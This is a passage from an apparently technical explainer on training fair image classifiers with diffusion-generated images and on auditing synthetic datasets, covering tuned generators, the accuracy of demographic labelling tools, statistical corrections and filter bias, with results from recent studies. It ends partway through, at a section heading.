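Averaged over the three datasets and all levels of skew, the method in *From Fake to Real* reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.3% with ordinary training in both steps. Using Group-DRO in the second step added about three points, and this combination scored 13 points higher than Group-DRO without the synthetic pretraining. Adding a balanced synthetic set to the photographs gave 52.6%, or 69.0% with a corrective method like Group-DRO. This suggests that such methods can undo most of the harm from mixing real and synthetic images, though they have to handle twice as many groups because real smiling men and synthetic smiling men count separately.

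### One generator for each group

Plain Stable Diffusion doesn't always draw what the prompt describes. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prompted it for waterbirds on land. More than half of the pictures contained water, even when they added a second prompt to avoid it. The pictures also looked unlike those in the dataset.

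The researchers therefore tuned the generator on the dataset's own groups, such as blond men. One version used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, and another used DreamBooth, which ties a made-up word in the prompt to a set of example pictures. DreamBooth was designed for three to five pictures of a single thing, while "blond men" covers many different people. In another version, they split each group into 3 to 20 clusters of similar pictures and tuned a generator on each.

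Each approach produced 5,000 images per group, and a CLIP-based filter kept the best three quarters. The researchers trained a classifier on these balanced images, then retrained only its last layer on all the real photographs. Keeping the earlier layers frozen limits how much of the skew can return. The table gives worst-group accuracy on three datasets. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, 95% of which match the type of bird. In CelebA, the label is blond hair, and 94% of the blond people are women. In UTKFace, the label is gender and the shortcut is age. For each dataset, the second column gives results for a version in which 99.9% of the images fit the pattern.

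| Training | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace | UTKFace, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, real only | 63.7% | 29.0% | 47.8% | 31.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Group-DRO, real only | 91.4% | 23.5% | 88.9% | 27.2% | 81.6% | 30.5% |
| Method of *From Fake to Real* | 69.5% | 57.3% | 68.9% | 22.8% | 67.4% | 55.0% |
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 74.6% | 69.9% | 76.4% | 77.1% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
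| One DreamBooth per group | 89.3% | 82.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| One DreamBooth per cluster | 88.1% | 84.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 60.5% |

At the original skew, Group-DRO beat the best method that used synthetic images by 2 to 6 points on each of the three datasets. On CelebA it was also better on average, at 92.9% against 88.4% for the clustered generators. A developer who has group labels and about a thousand images of the rarest group therefore has little reason to generate synthetic ones.

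When 99.9% of the images follow the pattern, the order reverses. Group-DRO fell to between 23% and 31%, while the clustered generators lost only two to four points on Waterbirds and CelebA. The UTKFace set normally has 739 pictures that go against the pattern. If the researchers kept all the others, the 99.9% version has about seven, too few for any weighting scheme to work. The generators can avoid this limit because they draw on images from the common groups. For example, the researchers made images of blond men by prompting the generator tuned on blond women for men.

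### Where the tuned generators fail

This borrowing worked badly for children's faces. In the 99.9% version of UTKFace, the clustered generators did seven points worse than plain Stable Diffusion. The worst group was girls, whose pictures came from generators tuned on boys. Many of these pictures were black and white or looked nothing like the dataset, and some showed boys.

Even at UTKFace's original skew, pretraining on images from plain Stable Diffusion left the worst group 12 points below ordinary training on photographs, and images from one DreamBooth per group left it 16 points below. Only the clustered version did better than ordinary training, and by less than two points. Basu and colleagues found that the single DreamBooth generated girls in a narrow range of ages and backgrounds. This lack of variety hurt the group even though the training images were balanced by count.

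Adding Group-DRO to the clustered pretraining didn't help either. At 99.9% skew, the combination gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.4% on CelebA, far above Group-DRO alone but well below the 81.8% from retraining the last layer.

The method in *From Fake to Real* looks much weaker here than in its own paper, and on the most skewed CelebA set it did worse than ordinary training. Basu and colleagues say it needs extensive tuning because it keeps training the whole network on skewed photographs. This is plausible because Qraitem and colleagues chose its settings separately for each level of skew. But the tasks also differ, with blond hair here and smiling in the original paper, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other.

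The strongest evidence against mixing also comes from Basu and colleagues, who trained classifiers in a single stage on both the CelebA photographs and images from the clustered generators.

| Training on CelebA | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 47.8% |
| All real photographs plus balanced synthetic images | 48.3% |
| Real and synthetic images, groups of equal size overall | 46.7% |
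| Balanced synthetic images only | 83.9% |
| Balanced synthetic images, then last layer on real | 84.1% |

The synthetic images that gave 83.9% on their own did not help when mixed with real photographs. Dilution could explain the second row, where real photographs far outnumber synthetic ones, but not the third, where the groups were equal in size, as in the smiling example after the repair. This is the expected result if the classifier told the two sources apart and kept the gender shortcut for real photographs. On Waterbirds, the mixtures reached about 78%, below the 88.1% from training in two stages but well above ordinary training, so how much mixing hurts varies with the dataset.

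In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) got a similar result with a different method. They doubled the training set with plain Stable Diffusion images from prompts that named only the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 44.6% to 44.1% on CelebA and from 73.2% to 70.5% on Waterbirds. Images from a tuned generator, aimed at rare clusters, raised the CelebA figure to only 49.8%. Retraining the last layer on synthetic images alone, in equal numbers per cluster, then raised it to 85.7%. That is still below Group-DRO, but the method doesn't need group labels, which many datasets lack.

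Mixing real and synthetic images can work when the synthetic ones are edited photographs. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, took pictures from the common groups and had a generator repaint only the part that determines the label, for example turning a dark-haired man into a blond man in the same setting. A program then discarded edits that had failed to change the classifier's answer or had changed it for the wrong reason. Luo and colleagues list the method's worst-group accuracy as 85.8% on CelebA and 93.0% on Waterbirds. Edited photographs are plausibly harder to tell from real ones than wholly generated pictures, but nobody has tested whether that is why they work.

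### A generator that learned the skew

The balanced sets depend on someone naming the group, either in the prompt or by tuning a generator on each group. In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) instead trained a diffusion model from scratch on skewed pictures and gave it only the label, not the group. One of their training sets was the 19,200 faces that Roos and colleagues also used, 99.5% of which show young women or old men. Two annotators found the skew in the generated images, and so did a program that counted the words in automatic captions, but the paper doesn't report what share of the images showed it.

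Ciranni and colleagues used this copying to find the exceptions to the skew, here the young men and old women, which is the hardest part of correcting a skew without group labels. A classifier trained on the real photographs soon memorises the few exceptions and labels them correctly, so its errors are a poor way to find them. They therefore trained a classifier only on generated images, 1,000 per label, and ran it on the real photographs. Because it had not been trained on those photographs, the ones it got wrong were probably exceptions.

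The paper reports that this method identified which pictures fitted the pattern with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on the faces. Those figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether they are shares of all pictures or averages of the accuracy on typical pictures and on exceptions. They would be impressive as averages, but as shares of all pictures they are worse than the result of calling every picture typical, which would be right for 95% of Waterbirds and 99.5% of the faces.

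The researchers then used the detector's guesses as the group labels for Group-DRO, and the results are better evidence that the detector worked. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.8%, almost the same as the 91.4% that Group-DRO reaches with true labels. On the faces, accuracy on the exceptions was 74.7%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary training. The guesses could hardly have helped so much unless the classifier had inherited the generator's skew and made its mistakes on the people who didn't fit that pattern.

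## Auditing a synthetic dataset: who the images show

Naming a group in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the images show it, and filtering out bad images can unbalance a set that started even. A developer who wants balanced training data therefore has to check who is in the images. The check has five steps: choose a reference population, find the faces, label each one's apparent gender, race and age, count the groups within each class, and test whether the shares differ from the reference by more than chance and labelling errors can explain.

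The audit should cover the images that will go into training, or at least images from the same prompts and settings, because changing one word of a prompt can change who appears. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with eight text-to-image models, four Western and four Chinese, using one plain prompt and six that named an emotion. Averaged over the models, people aged 20 to 39 made up 80% of the faces from the plain prompt but 40% when the prompt asked for an angry person. The prompt's language also mattered, at least for the Chinese generator Kolors, where women were 46% of the faces for the English prompt and 0.3% for a gender-neutral Chinese one.

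### Choosing a reference population

Most of the eight models generated far too many white faces compared with the world population, which is about 11% white according to United Nations figures. The surplus was smaller for the Western models when the comparison was with the populations of the United States and Europe. The age skew remained in both comparisons.

The world figures for race are rough. No UN table counts people by race, so Wei and colleagues assigned each country's population to one racial group, except in racially mixed countries such as the United States, where they used census data.

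Other researchers avoid the problem by aiming for equal shares, as Sambandham and Schön (2026) did in *Embedding Arithmetic* because they considered the right mix for each profession subjective. For training data, the choice should depend on what the classifier is for. Equal shares within each label make sense if the aim is to stop the classifier using gender as a cue. If the training set is meant to resemble the people the classifier will be used on, it makes sense to use workforce figures from the country where it will be used. The auditor should choose before counting, because it is easy to find a reference afterwards that makes a dataset look good.

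### Finding the faces

A detection program finds the faces and cuts them out for labelling. With the plain prompt, at most 1.8% of any model's images had no detected face. With "fearful" in the prompt, the share rose to 21% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 29% for Wan2.1, partly because the models often drew people covering their faces with their hands.

Wei and colleagues replaced images without a detected face with new ones, which is reasonable in a study of generators. In an audit of a finished dataset, those images stay in the training set. If the detector misses the face in 20% of the images under "doctor" and half of the remaining faces are women, the true share of women could be from 40% to 60%. The auditor should report the share of images without a detected face for each label and have people label some of them by hand.

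Small faces cause a similar problem. The most common labelling tool in these audits is a classifier trained on the FairFace photographs, which include only faces of at least 50 by 50 pixels (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019). The tool's accuracy on smaller faces is therefore uncertain, and a picture of a doctor on a crowded ward may contain several.

### How well the tools label generated faces

Kärkkäinen and Joo collected 108,501 photographs, balanced across seven racial groups, and kept a label only if at least two of three online workers agreed on it. A classifier trained on these photographs was tested on new ones from other sources, and its accuracy in classifying gender differed by less than one percentage point between men and women. When the same network was trained on LFWA+, an older collection with a much larger share of white faces, the gap was 32 percentage points.

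Generated faces have no true gender or race, so researchers test the tools that label these traits on images whose prompts name both, and count a label as correct if it matches the prompt. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, tested three tools on 1,832 faces from FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. FairFace and CLIP matched the prompted race for about 95% of the faces and DeepFace for 88%. All three matched the prompted gender more often than the prompted race.

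Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) got much worse results for some tools in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. They made 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium to study what they call algorithmic lookism, the tendency of generators to give attractive faces to people described as having good qualities. Their prompts named a race and a gender, and usually a quality such as "happy" or "untrustworthy". The table compares gender accuracy in the two studies. The last three columns are for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

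| Tool | 1,832 faces, men and women together | Men, no quality named | Women, no quality named | "Unhappy" women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 99.7% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 91.3% |
| CLIP | 99.9% | – | – | – |
| DeepFace | 92.7% | 99.6% | 51.1% | 11.3% |
| InsightFace | – | 87.5% | 80.9% | 28.5% |

FairFace and DeepFace almost always classified men correctly, but InsightFace's accuracy on men fell as low as 72.5% for some prompts. The classifiers were less accurate on women, and least accurate on Black women. When the prompt named no quality, such as "unhappy", DeepFace recognised only 32.5% of the Black women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 as women, while FairFace recognised 95.5%. DeepFace still did poorly on images from the newer generator, recognising only 9.7% of the women generated from "unhappy" prompts.

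The two studies conflict less than the table suggests, because averaging men and women hides a failure on one group. When prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium named no quality, DeepFace recognised 100% of the men and 76.5% of the women, an average of 88%, not far below 92.7%. Sambandham and Schön also used plain prompts and kept only images in which a detector found the right number of faces, so they may have had fewer difficult pictures. Doh and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew "unhappy" women as older, less groomed and without makeup. A tool that relies on such cues would probably classify many of them as men.

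The generator may have caused some of these failures by drawing a man when the prompt asked for a woman. It can't have caused most of them, because FairFace labelled 91% of the "unhappy" women as women. Wei and colleagues also found that FairFace recognised at least 97% of women for each of the six emotions. Of the tools tested, it is the best choice for gender. All these tests may overstate the tools' accuracy, though, because a prompt for "a Black woman" may produce a more typical face than a prompt that leaves race and gender open, and many training images are made with open prompts.

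Race is harder to label. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön first tested six racial groups. FairFace often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian, and the researchers then dropped those two groups. CLIP's accuracy on race was 85% with six groups and 95% with the remaining four, so some of the improvement probably comes from having fewer groups to choose from.

Wei and colleagues found FairFace much less accurate on Latino and Indian faces than on other groups in a set of real photographs, so they merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces into "Others". In a follow-up study of 300 generated faces, 19 volunteers identified 96% of the Asian faces, 97% of the Black ones and 89% of the white ones, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces.

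FairFace's accuracy on race also varied with emotion. It labelled 70% of the happy white faces as white, compared with 80% of the disgusted ones. The measured share of white faces rose from 49% for the plain prompt to 81% for "disgusted". If FairFace recognises white faces as often in the plain images as in the happy ones, better recognition alone would have raised the share from 49% to about 56%, so most of the rise is real.

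Age labels are the least accurate. FairFace assigned 73% of real test faces to the correct age band, and most of its errors were off by one band.

### Counting under each label

Overall shares can completely hide an association skew. Suppose a generated dataset has 500 doctors and 500 nurses, and that in the real world, as in the earlier invented example, 40% of doctors and 88% of nurses are women.

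| | Doctors | Nurses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the generated images | 50 (10%) | 450 (90%) | 500 (50%) |
| Women in the real workforce | 40% | 88% | 64% |

The dataset as a whole is balanced between women and men, which hides the fact that each label is 40 points away from an even split. Compared with the workforce, the share of women is nearly right among the nurses but 30 points too low among the doctors.

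Combinations of traits need their own counts for the same reason. In the emotion study, 14% of the plain-prompt faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium were Black and 17% were female. If race, sex and age were independent, 2.3% of the faces would be young Black women, but only 0.6% were. Wei and colleagues report similar shortfalls for FLUX (1.9% against 2.5%) and Qwen-Image (1.7% against 2.1%), but with 1,000 faces per model, chance could easily produce differences that small. In four other models the share was zero, mainly because they generated hardly any Black faces, which a count by race alone would have shown.

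### How far off can a share be?

An auditor who draws conclusions about a generator from a sample of its images has to allow for sampling error. The standard error of a share p measured on n images is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With 100 images per occupation and a share near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the usual 95% range extends about 10 points either way. A count of 42 women in 100 is therefore compatible with an even split. Halving the range takes four times as many images. If a very rare group appears in none of n images, its true share is probably below 3 ÷ n, so none in 1,000 suggests less than 0.3%.

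If the auditor labels every image in a finished dataset, the dataset's own demographic shares have labelling error but no sampling error. An audit that tests many classes needs a stricter significance threshold, because at the usual 5% level, testing 40 perfectly balanced occupations would flag about two by chance.

Taking more images doesn't reduce labelling error. If a tool recognises a fraction W of women and M of men, then

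measured share of women = true share × W + (1 − true share) × (1 − M).

With W = 85%, M = 99% and a true share of 30%, the tool finds 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 26.2% women. Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (measured share + M − 1) ÷ (W + M − 1).

Here that is 0.252 ÷ 0.84, which recovers 30%.

The tool's average accuracy isn't enough for this calculation. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) points out that two classifiers with similar average accuracy can produce quite different errors in the measured share. Both tools below are right 92% of the time on a balanced set.

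| True share of women | Tool right on 85% of women, 99% of men | Tool right on 92% of both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4% | 16.4% |
| 30% | 26.2% | 33.2% |
| 50% | 43.0% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 76.6% | 83.6% |

Corrections of this kind work well in other settings. In one experiment on census records, *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) compared ways of estimating a gap between groups without records of group membership. Simply counting a classifier's guesses gave an average error of 0.15, which fell to 0.03 when the count was corrected.

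The correction is accurate only if W and M are, so they should be estimated from a few hundred hand-labelled images in the dataset itself. A poor tool also magnifies sampling error, because the formula divides by W + M − 1. For DeepFace on Stable Diffusion 2.1's faces with no quality named, W + M − 1 is about 0.5, which doubles the error. For "unhappy" women it is about 0.1, which multiplies the error by about ten.

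An uncorrected audit with such a tool can be badly wrong. If DeepFace recognises 51.1% of women and 99.6% of men, it would label about 26% of a balanced set as female. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to audit occupations, but when they checked 50 labels by eye, they found 2 wrong. At the recognition rates above, about a quarter of the labels in a balanced set would be wrong.

### A complete audit of two face datasets

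*Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) combined labelling and testing in one procedure. The researchers tried it on 1,500 photographs from CelebA and 10,000 generated faces from the company Generated Photos, a set designed to have nearly equal numbers of four racial groups. Three people also labelled every face by hand, so the researchers could compare the automatic audit with a manual one.

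The researchers used FairFace to label age and gender. Its gender labels matched the annotators' for 94.5% of the generated faces and 97.2% of the photographs. They recorded skin type instead of race, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists created to describe how skin reacts to sun. The scale runs from type I (very fair, always burns) to type VI (black skin). The annotators couldn't reliably tell types III and IV apart, so the researchers merged them.

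To predict skin type, they took a pretrained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and trained a small network on top of it. They also gave it colour measurements from the skin, including the *individual typology angle*:

angle = arctan((L − 50) ÷ b) × 180 ÷ π,

where L is the lightness of the skin and b is how yellow it is. With b = 15, skin of lightness 70 has an angle of 53° and skin of lightness 40 an angle of −34°. The angle added less than a point of accuracy, perhaps because the pretrained network already captured skin colour, and it can't capture hair and eye colour, which also determine the type. The finished classifier was right for about 76% of the generated faces and at most 65% of the CelebA photographs. On the generated faces, nearly every mistake was off by a single type.

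The *parity test* compares the share of one group with a reference, such as 50% for women or world estimates for age and skin type. The *equal representation test* compares men with women, for example to see whether skin type VI is equally common in both. Each uses three standard statistical tests, and a group fails if at least two of them show a difference.

To allow for labelling errors in the parity test, the program measures the tool's accuracy on hand-labelled images. If the tool is wrong 8% of the time, the program replaces a random 8% of its labels with labels drawn from the reference population. It repeats this many times and takes the median result. In the equal representation test, the program randomly swaps some of the predicted genders and replaces some of the predicted ages or skin types with hand-made labels for people of the same gender.

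These changes mostly make the audit more lenient. With the allowance, 20 of 135 parity tests found no difference from the reference, compared with 6 without it. In the equal representation tests, the allowance changed 88 of 126 results and made 84 of those more lenient.

Replacing some labels with coin flips makes the test more lenient but doesn't correct for the tool's bias. Given 10,000 images, half of them of women, the tool that recognises 85% of women and 99% of men would label 43% as women. Replacing 8% of its labels with coin flips raises that to 43.6%. With a standard error of half a percentage point, the test would still flag the balanced set as skewed. The formula above would recover 50% because it accounts for the tool misclassifying women more often than men.

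The audit found that both datasets differed from the world population in gender, skin type and most age groups. The table gives the hand-labelled skin types.

| Skin type | World estimate | Generated faces | CelebA sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4% | 8.5% | 22% |
| II | 15% | 33.6% | 56.3% |
| III–IV | 50% | 32.6% | 9.7% |
| V | 19% | 15.2% | 9.5% |
| VI | 12% | 10.0% | 2.4% |

The *total variation distance* between two columns is half the sum of their absolute differences. It is the share of faces that would have to change skin type to match the reference. The distance is about 23% for the generated faces and 59% for the photographs, so the generated set is far closer to the world's mix of skin types, although its makers balanced it by racial group and not by skin type.

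Skin type and gender were also linked. Among the generated faces, 10% of women and 7% of men had type I skin, while 9% of women and 12% of men had type VI. The reported gap in CelebA is much larger, with type I skin in 2% of women and 31% of men. The CelebA figures call for caution because, judging from the overall shares, only about 30% of the sampled people were women, compared with 58% in the full collection.

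The audit reports no link between gender and age among the generated faces, yet 69% of the women and 50% of the men were in their twenties. The standard error of that difference is about one percentage point in a set this large, so the gap is not due to chance. The share of children under three also passed the parity test, though they made up 0.3% of the generated faces and 2% of the world population. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that the equal representation test leans towards finding no difference, which they prefer to discouraging users with false alarms. A developer who wants to find skews should therefore look at the size of each difference as well as the test result.

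### What the labels leave out

All these tools sort faces into men and women by appearance. A generated face has no gender identity to misclassify, but a classifier trained on it will be used on people who have one. An audit with two categories can't detect that non-binary people are missing from a dataset. Wei and colleagues argue that a better classifier wouldn't fix this, and suggest that auditors work with non-binary people.

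Broad racial categories hide gaps in the same way. Doh and colleagues found that when they asked for "Asian" faces, both versions of Stable Diffusion generated only people who looked Chinese, Korean or Japanese. An audit that only counted Asian faces would miss the absence of South and Southeast Asian people. It would also miss that everyone labelled "Others" was Latino, or that no one had type IV skin if it merged that type with type III.

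Kärkkäinen and Joo adapted FairFace's race categories from the US census and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few photographs of them. An audit that relies on FairFace therefore can't show whether a dataset includes these groups.

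## Auditing a synthetic dataset: associations, variety and a trial classifier

A classifier may treat men and women differently even if its training set has equal numbers of each under every label. In a set of generated images of doctors, for example, all the men might be in operating theatres and all the women in corridors. Counting the images in each group won't reveal such associations or a lack of variety within a group, and it can't show whether either fault is big enough to affect a classifier.

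### Blacking out the people

An auditor can look for hidden associations by blacking out the people in photographs and training a classifier to guess their gender from what remains. In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) did this with COCO, the set of captioned photographs that Chen and colleagues used for their captioning models. They labelled a photograph male if its five captions contained masculine words and no feminine ones, and female if the reverse was true. This gave 30,541 training photographs of men and 11,781 of women. They put a black rectangle over every person, trained a network on the result and tested it on new photographs.

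They scored the guesses by AUC (area under the curve), which the medical studies call AUROC. Here it measures how well the guesses rank pictures of men above pictures of women, and random guessing scores 50%.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 71.9% |
| Photographs with the people blacked out | 63.4% |
| Captions with gendered words made neutral | 78.0% |

When the researchers blacked out the people, the classifier kept about three fifths of its advantage over guessing. They also sorted the captions into 20 topics and found men over-represented in sports, and women in kitchens, bathrooms, streets and parks. Gender was easier to predict from the captions than from the pictures, so anyone who trains an image-and-text model on generated images should run the test on the prompts too.

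For a labelled training set, the test should run separately within each label. If most generated doctors are men, a hospital background will predict "man" across the whole dataset, but counting the men and women under each label would already have shown that imbalance. Within "doctor", a score well above 50% means that the surroundings of male and female doctors differ. Running the same test on real photographs of doctors shows whether the generator added the difference. Scores are noisy for small classes. With 50 men and 50 women among the test pictures, random guessing could give a score anywhere from about 39% to 61%.

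The mask hides the person's age, clothes and pose along with the face, so this test can't detect that the smiling men in a dataset are older than the unsmiling ones. The auditor needs to compare age labels to find that. A rectangular mask can also leak information, because it shows the person's height and position in the frame. A classifier trained on the rectangles alone would show how much of the score comes from them. A low score doesn't prove that the backgrounds are free of associations, since a weak network may fail to find them. The network in *Balancing the Picture* reached only 71.9% with the people in full view.

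Smith, Farinha and colleagues also tried a remedy. They used an image-editing model to make a male and a female version of each person while keeping the background fixed, then filtered out poor edits. The two groups therefore have matching backgrounds. But the researchers warn that the editing model has its own biases and may reduce gender to a few stereotyped features.

### Comparing variety group by group

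An auditor can calculate coverage, the measure that Adamkiewicz and colleagues used, for each group under each label. For female doctors, for example, coverage is the share of real photographs that have at least one generated image closer to them than their fifth-nearest real photograph. If coverage is 70% for men and 35% for women, the generated images of women leave out much more of the variety in the real photographs.

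The comparison is fair only if all groups have the same number of real images and the same number of generated images. Coverage rises with the number of generated images. It also tends to rise when there are few real images, because they lie further apart and the program searches a wider area around each one. If the numbers differ between groups, a rare group could therefore look better covered than a common one.

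Coverage needs real photographs of each group, which a developer who turned to a generator may not have. A diversity score can work without them. Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, built one to measure how varied a generator's pictures of a country are. Language models write questions about an object, such as what shape a house's roof is, and list possible answers. A vision-language model then answers the questions for every image, and the score for each question is

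score = (exp(H) − 1) ÷ (number of possible answers − 1),

where H is the entropy, or minus the sum of p × ln p over the answers' shares p. The term exp(H) is the effective number of answers. If four kinds of roof each appear in a quarter of the images, it is 4 and the score is 1. If one kind appears in 85% of the images and the others in 5% each, it is 1.8 and the score is 0.27.

The researchers used FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 160,000 images of ten kinds of object in 16 countries. They also scored GeoDE, a collection of real photographs from around the world.

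| Variety in | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The object's appearance | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| The background | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| How well maintained the object looks | 0.34 | 0.61 |

The real photographs score well below 1, so an even spread of answers is the wrong target for a training set. Real roofs aren't evenly divided among all possible shapes, and a score means little until the auditor has a real collection to compare it with.

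The questions show where variety has narrowed. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, 99% of Egyptian houses were made of stone, and 77% of all the generated pictures of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road. The Vendi score, a common measure based on the overall similarity between images, would miss some of this. Its correlation with variety in objects' appearance was 0.56, but its correlation with variety in maintenance was only 0.06.

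*GeoDiv* scores houses, cars and plates of food, so anyone auditing a dataset of people would have to write new questions about hair, clothing, pose, lighting and setting, and score each group separately. The results would depend on the model that answers the questions. The best model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 86% of 240 test questions, and its errors on people could differ by group. Scoring each question separately also hides how attributes combine. If half of the women in a dataset are old and half are young, and half are in kitchens and half in offices, the age and setting questions both score 1 even if every old woman is in a kitchen.

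### Filters that change the mix

Developers often generate more images than they need and keep the best. If a filter keeps 80% of lighter-skinned faces and 60% of darker-skinned ones, a set that started evenly split ends up 57% lighter-skinned. Filtering made the RoentGen-v2 X-rays and the SynthFaces identities less balanced in this way. Those filters checked images against their labels or removed duplicates and defects. Other filters use a learned *aesthetic scorer*, a model that scores each picture's quality.

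Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested whether four such scorers favour lighter or darker skin. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in each image in small steps and left every other pixel unchanged, so that only skin tone could explain a change in score. The test used 54 faces generated with SDXL and 210 photographs from FairFace. To imitate filtering, Xu then had each scorer pick the best of four candidates and compared the skin tone of its picks with that of random picks. The table gives the difference in the individual typology angle, where a negative number means the scorer's picks had darker skin.

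| Scorer | Generated faces | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

On generated faces alone, LAION-Aesthetics seems to have a strong preference for darker skin, equivalent to about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. On photographs, that preference disappears and HPSv2's preference reverses. Xu attributes the large effects to the way SDXL renders different skin tones. LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore generally gave the original photograph the highest score, and lower scores to versions with lighter or darker skin. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the scores about as much. Xu concludes that these two scorers mainly penalise departures from the original picture, and that tests on synthetic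 images alone can give the wrong direction and size for a bias.

That warning is sound for anyone who wants to know how a scorer treats photographs. But a developer who filters SDXL faces is filtering synthetic images, so an effect that appears only on synthetic images can still change the dataset. The effect may differ in size, because the candidates in the audit were edited copies of a face, while the images a developer filters differ in many other ways.

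Skin lightness is also only one part of how people perceive race. Xu reports that an earlier audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues compared whole racial categories. After that team optimised images to score highly on ImageReward or HPS, more than 80% of the Black people in them registered as white. A near-zero result for skin lightness therefore doesn't show that a scorer is free of racial bias. The simplest safeguard is to run every filter at its actual settings and count the groups under each label before and after.

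### Training a trial classifier

These checks don't show whether a skew affects the classifier. To find out, a developer can first train a small classifier separately on three image sets of equal size, one real, one synthetic and one an even mix. The developer should use the same network and settings each time and test on real photographs with group labels. A developer who plans to add synthetic images to all the available photographs also needs to train on those photographs alone. If the developer plans to pretrain on synthetic images, the trial must do the same, because the order of training made a large difference in the experiments on gender shortcuts.

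A number called the *seed* fixes the random choices made in training. Repeating each run with at least five seeds, and a fresh sample of the generated images each time, shows how much the results vary by chance. More seeds can't make up for a small test set, though. If accuracy is near 80% for both groups, it takes about 1,000 test images per group for a true five-point gap to be statistically significant four times out of five.

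The developer should decide before training what result would stop the project, because almost any gap between groups can look tolerable after the money is spent. The rule should limit both the gap and any drop in each group's performance, since a limit on the gap alone could be met by making the classifier worse for the better-served groups. For example, the developer might stop if any group's true positive rate falls more than three points below its rate in the real-data run, or if the gap widens by more than three points. These thresholds are invented for illustration.

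| Training set | Female doctors recognised | Male doctors recognised | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 84% | 88% | 4 points | Baseline |
| Synthetic, prompt names only the job | 70% | 86% | 16 points | Stop: women lose 14 points |
| Synthetic, prompt names the gender | 74% | 76% | 2 points | Stop: both groups lose at least 10 |
| Half real, half synthetic | 82% | 88% | 6 points | Continue |

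The real-data baseline is also necessary because test photographs have associations of their own. Smith, Farinha and colleagues tested a search program that matches captions by the words they share. They first replaced gendered words with neutral ones, so the program could not favour either gender directly. On a COCO test set with equal numbers of men and women, it still scored 0.18 on a measure of gender skew where 0 means no skew, almost the same as CLIP's 0.19. Random ranking scored 0.07.

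Even a well-run trial has limits. Hall and colleagues found that very small networks amplified skews more than medium-sized ones, so a small trial model may not behave like the final one. A trial can also reveal gaps only between groups that someone has labelled in the test images.

### An audit of protest images

In *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis*, Archbold, Hassan and colleagues (2026) audited both a set of synthetic images and the predictions of a classifier trained on them. They wanted to let researchers study protests without handling photographs that could identify protesters. They trained StyleGAN3, an image generator, on 32,611 photographs from social media, using labels such as "police" or "fire" instead of prompts. They then generated one synthetic image for each photograph's set of labels. They trained the classifier on these images to detect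 protests, estimate violence and recognise ten features of the scene, and tested it on 8,153 real photographs.

They sampled 2,500 images from each training set, found the faces and labelled their apparent age, gender and race. The synthetic set had much the same mix as the real one. When they pretrained the generator on news photographs of protests, its images showed more women, Black people and people in their thirties. When they pretrained it on pictures of crowds, far fewer faces were detectable, so the mix was measured from a smaller share of the people shown.

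Archbold and colleagues measured the demographic parity difference between groups for each predicted label. The classifier predicted "protest" more often for pictures of women and of people the tool labelled Indian, and it predicted violence slightly more often for people with darker skin. The largest gaps were between age groups. They call the differences modest and attribute some of them to small group sizes.

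This design can't show whether the synthetic images caused the gaps. The measure doesn't account for the correct labels, so if the test photographs of women show protests more often, even a perfect classifier would have a gap. Comparing true positive rates would have avoided this problem. The study also reports gaps only for classifiers trained on synthetic images, so there is no baseline from a classifier trained on the photographs.

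The labels are also unreliable. On 100 hand-labelled protest images, the tool was right about gender for 72.5% of faces, race for 60.9% and age for 36.2%. Most of the errors came from poor light and from small or partly hidden faces. Random errors mix the groups together and make a gap look smaller. With equal numbers of men and women, and 72.5% of each labelled correctly, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 4.5. Errors that depend on the scene can also create a gap. If the tool guesses "young" for faces in dark, crowded pictures, a classifier that links such pictures with violence will seem to link young people with violence.

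### Who is missing from a diverse-looking set

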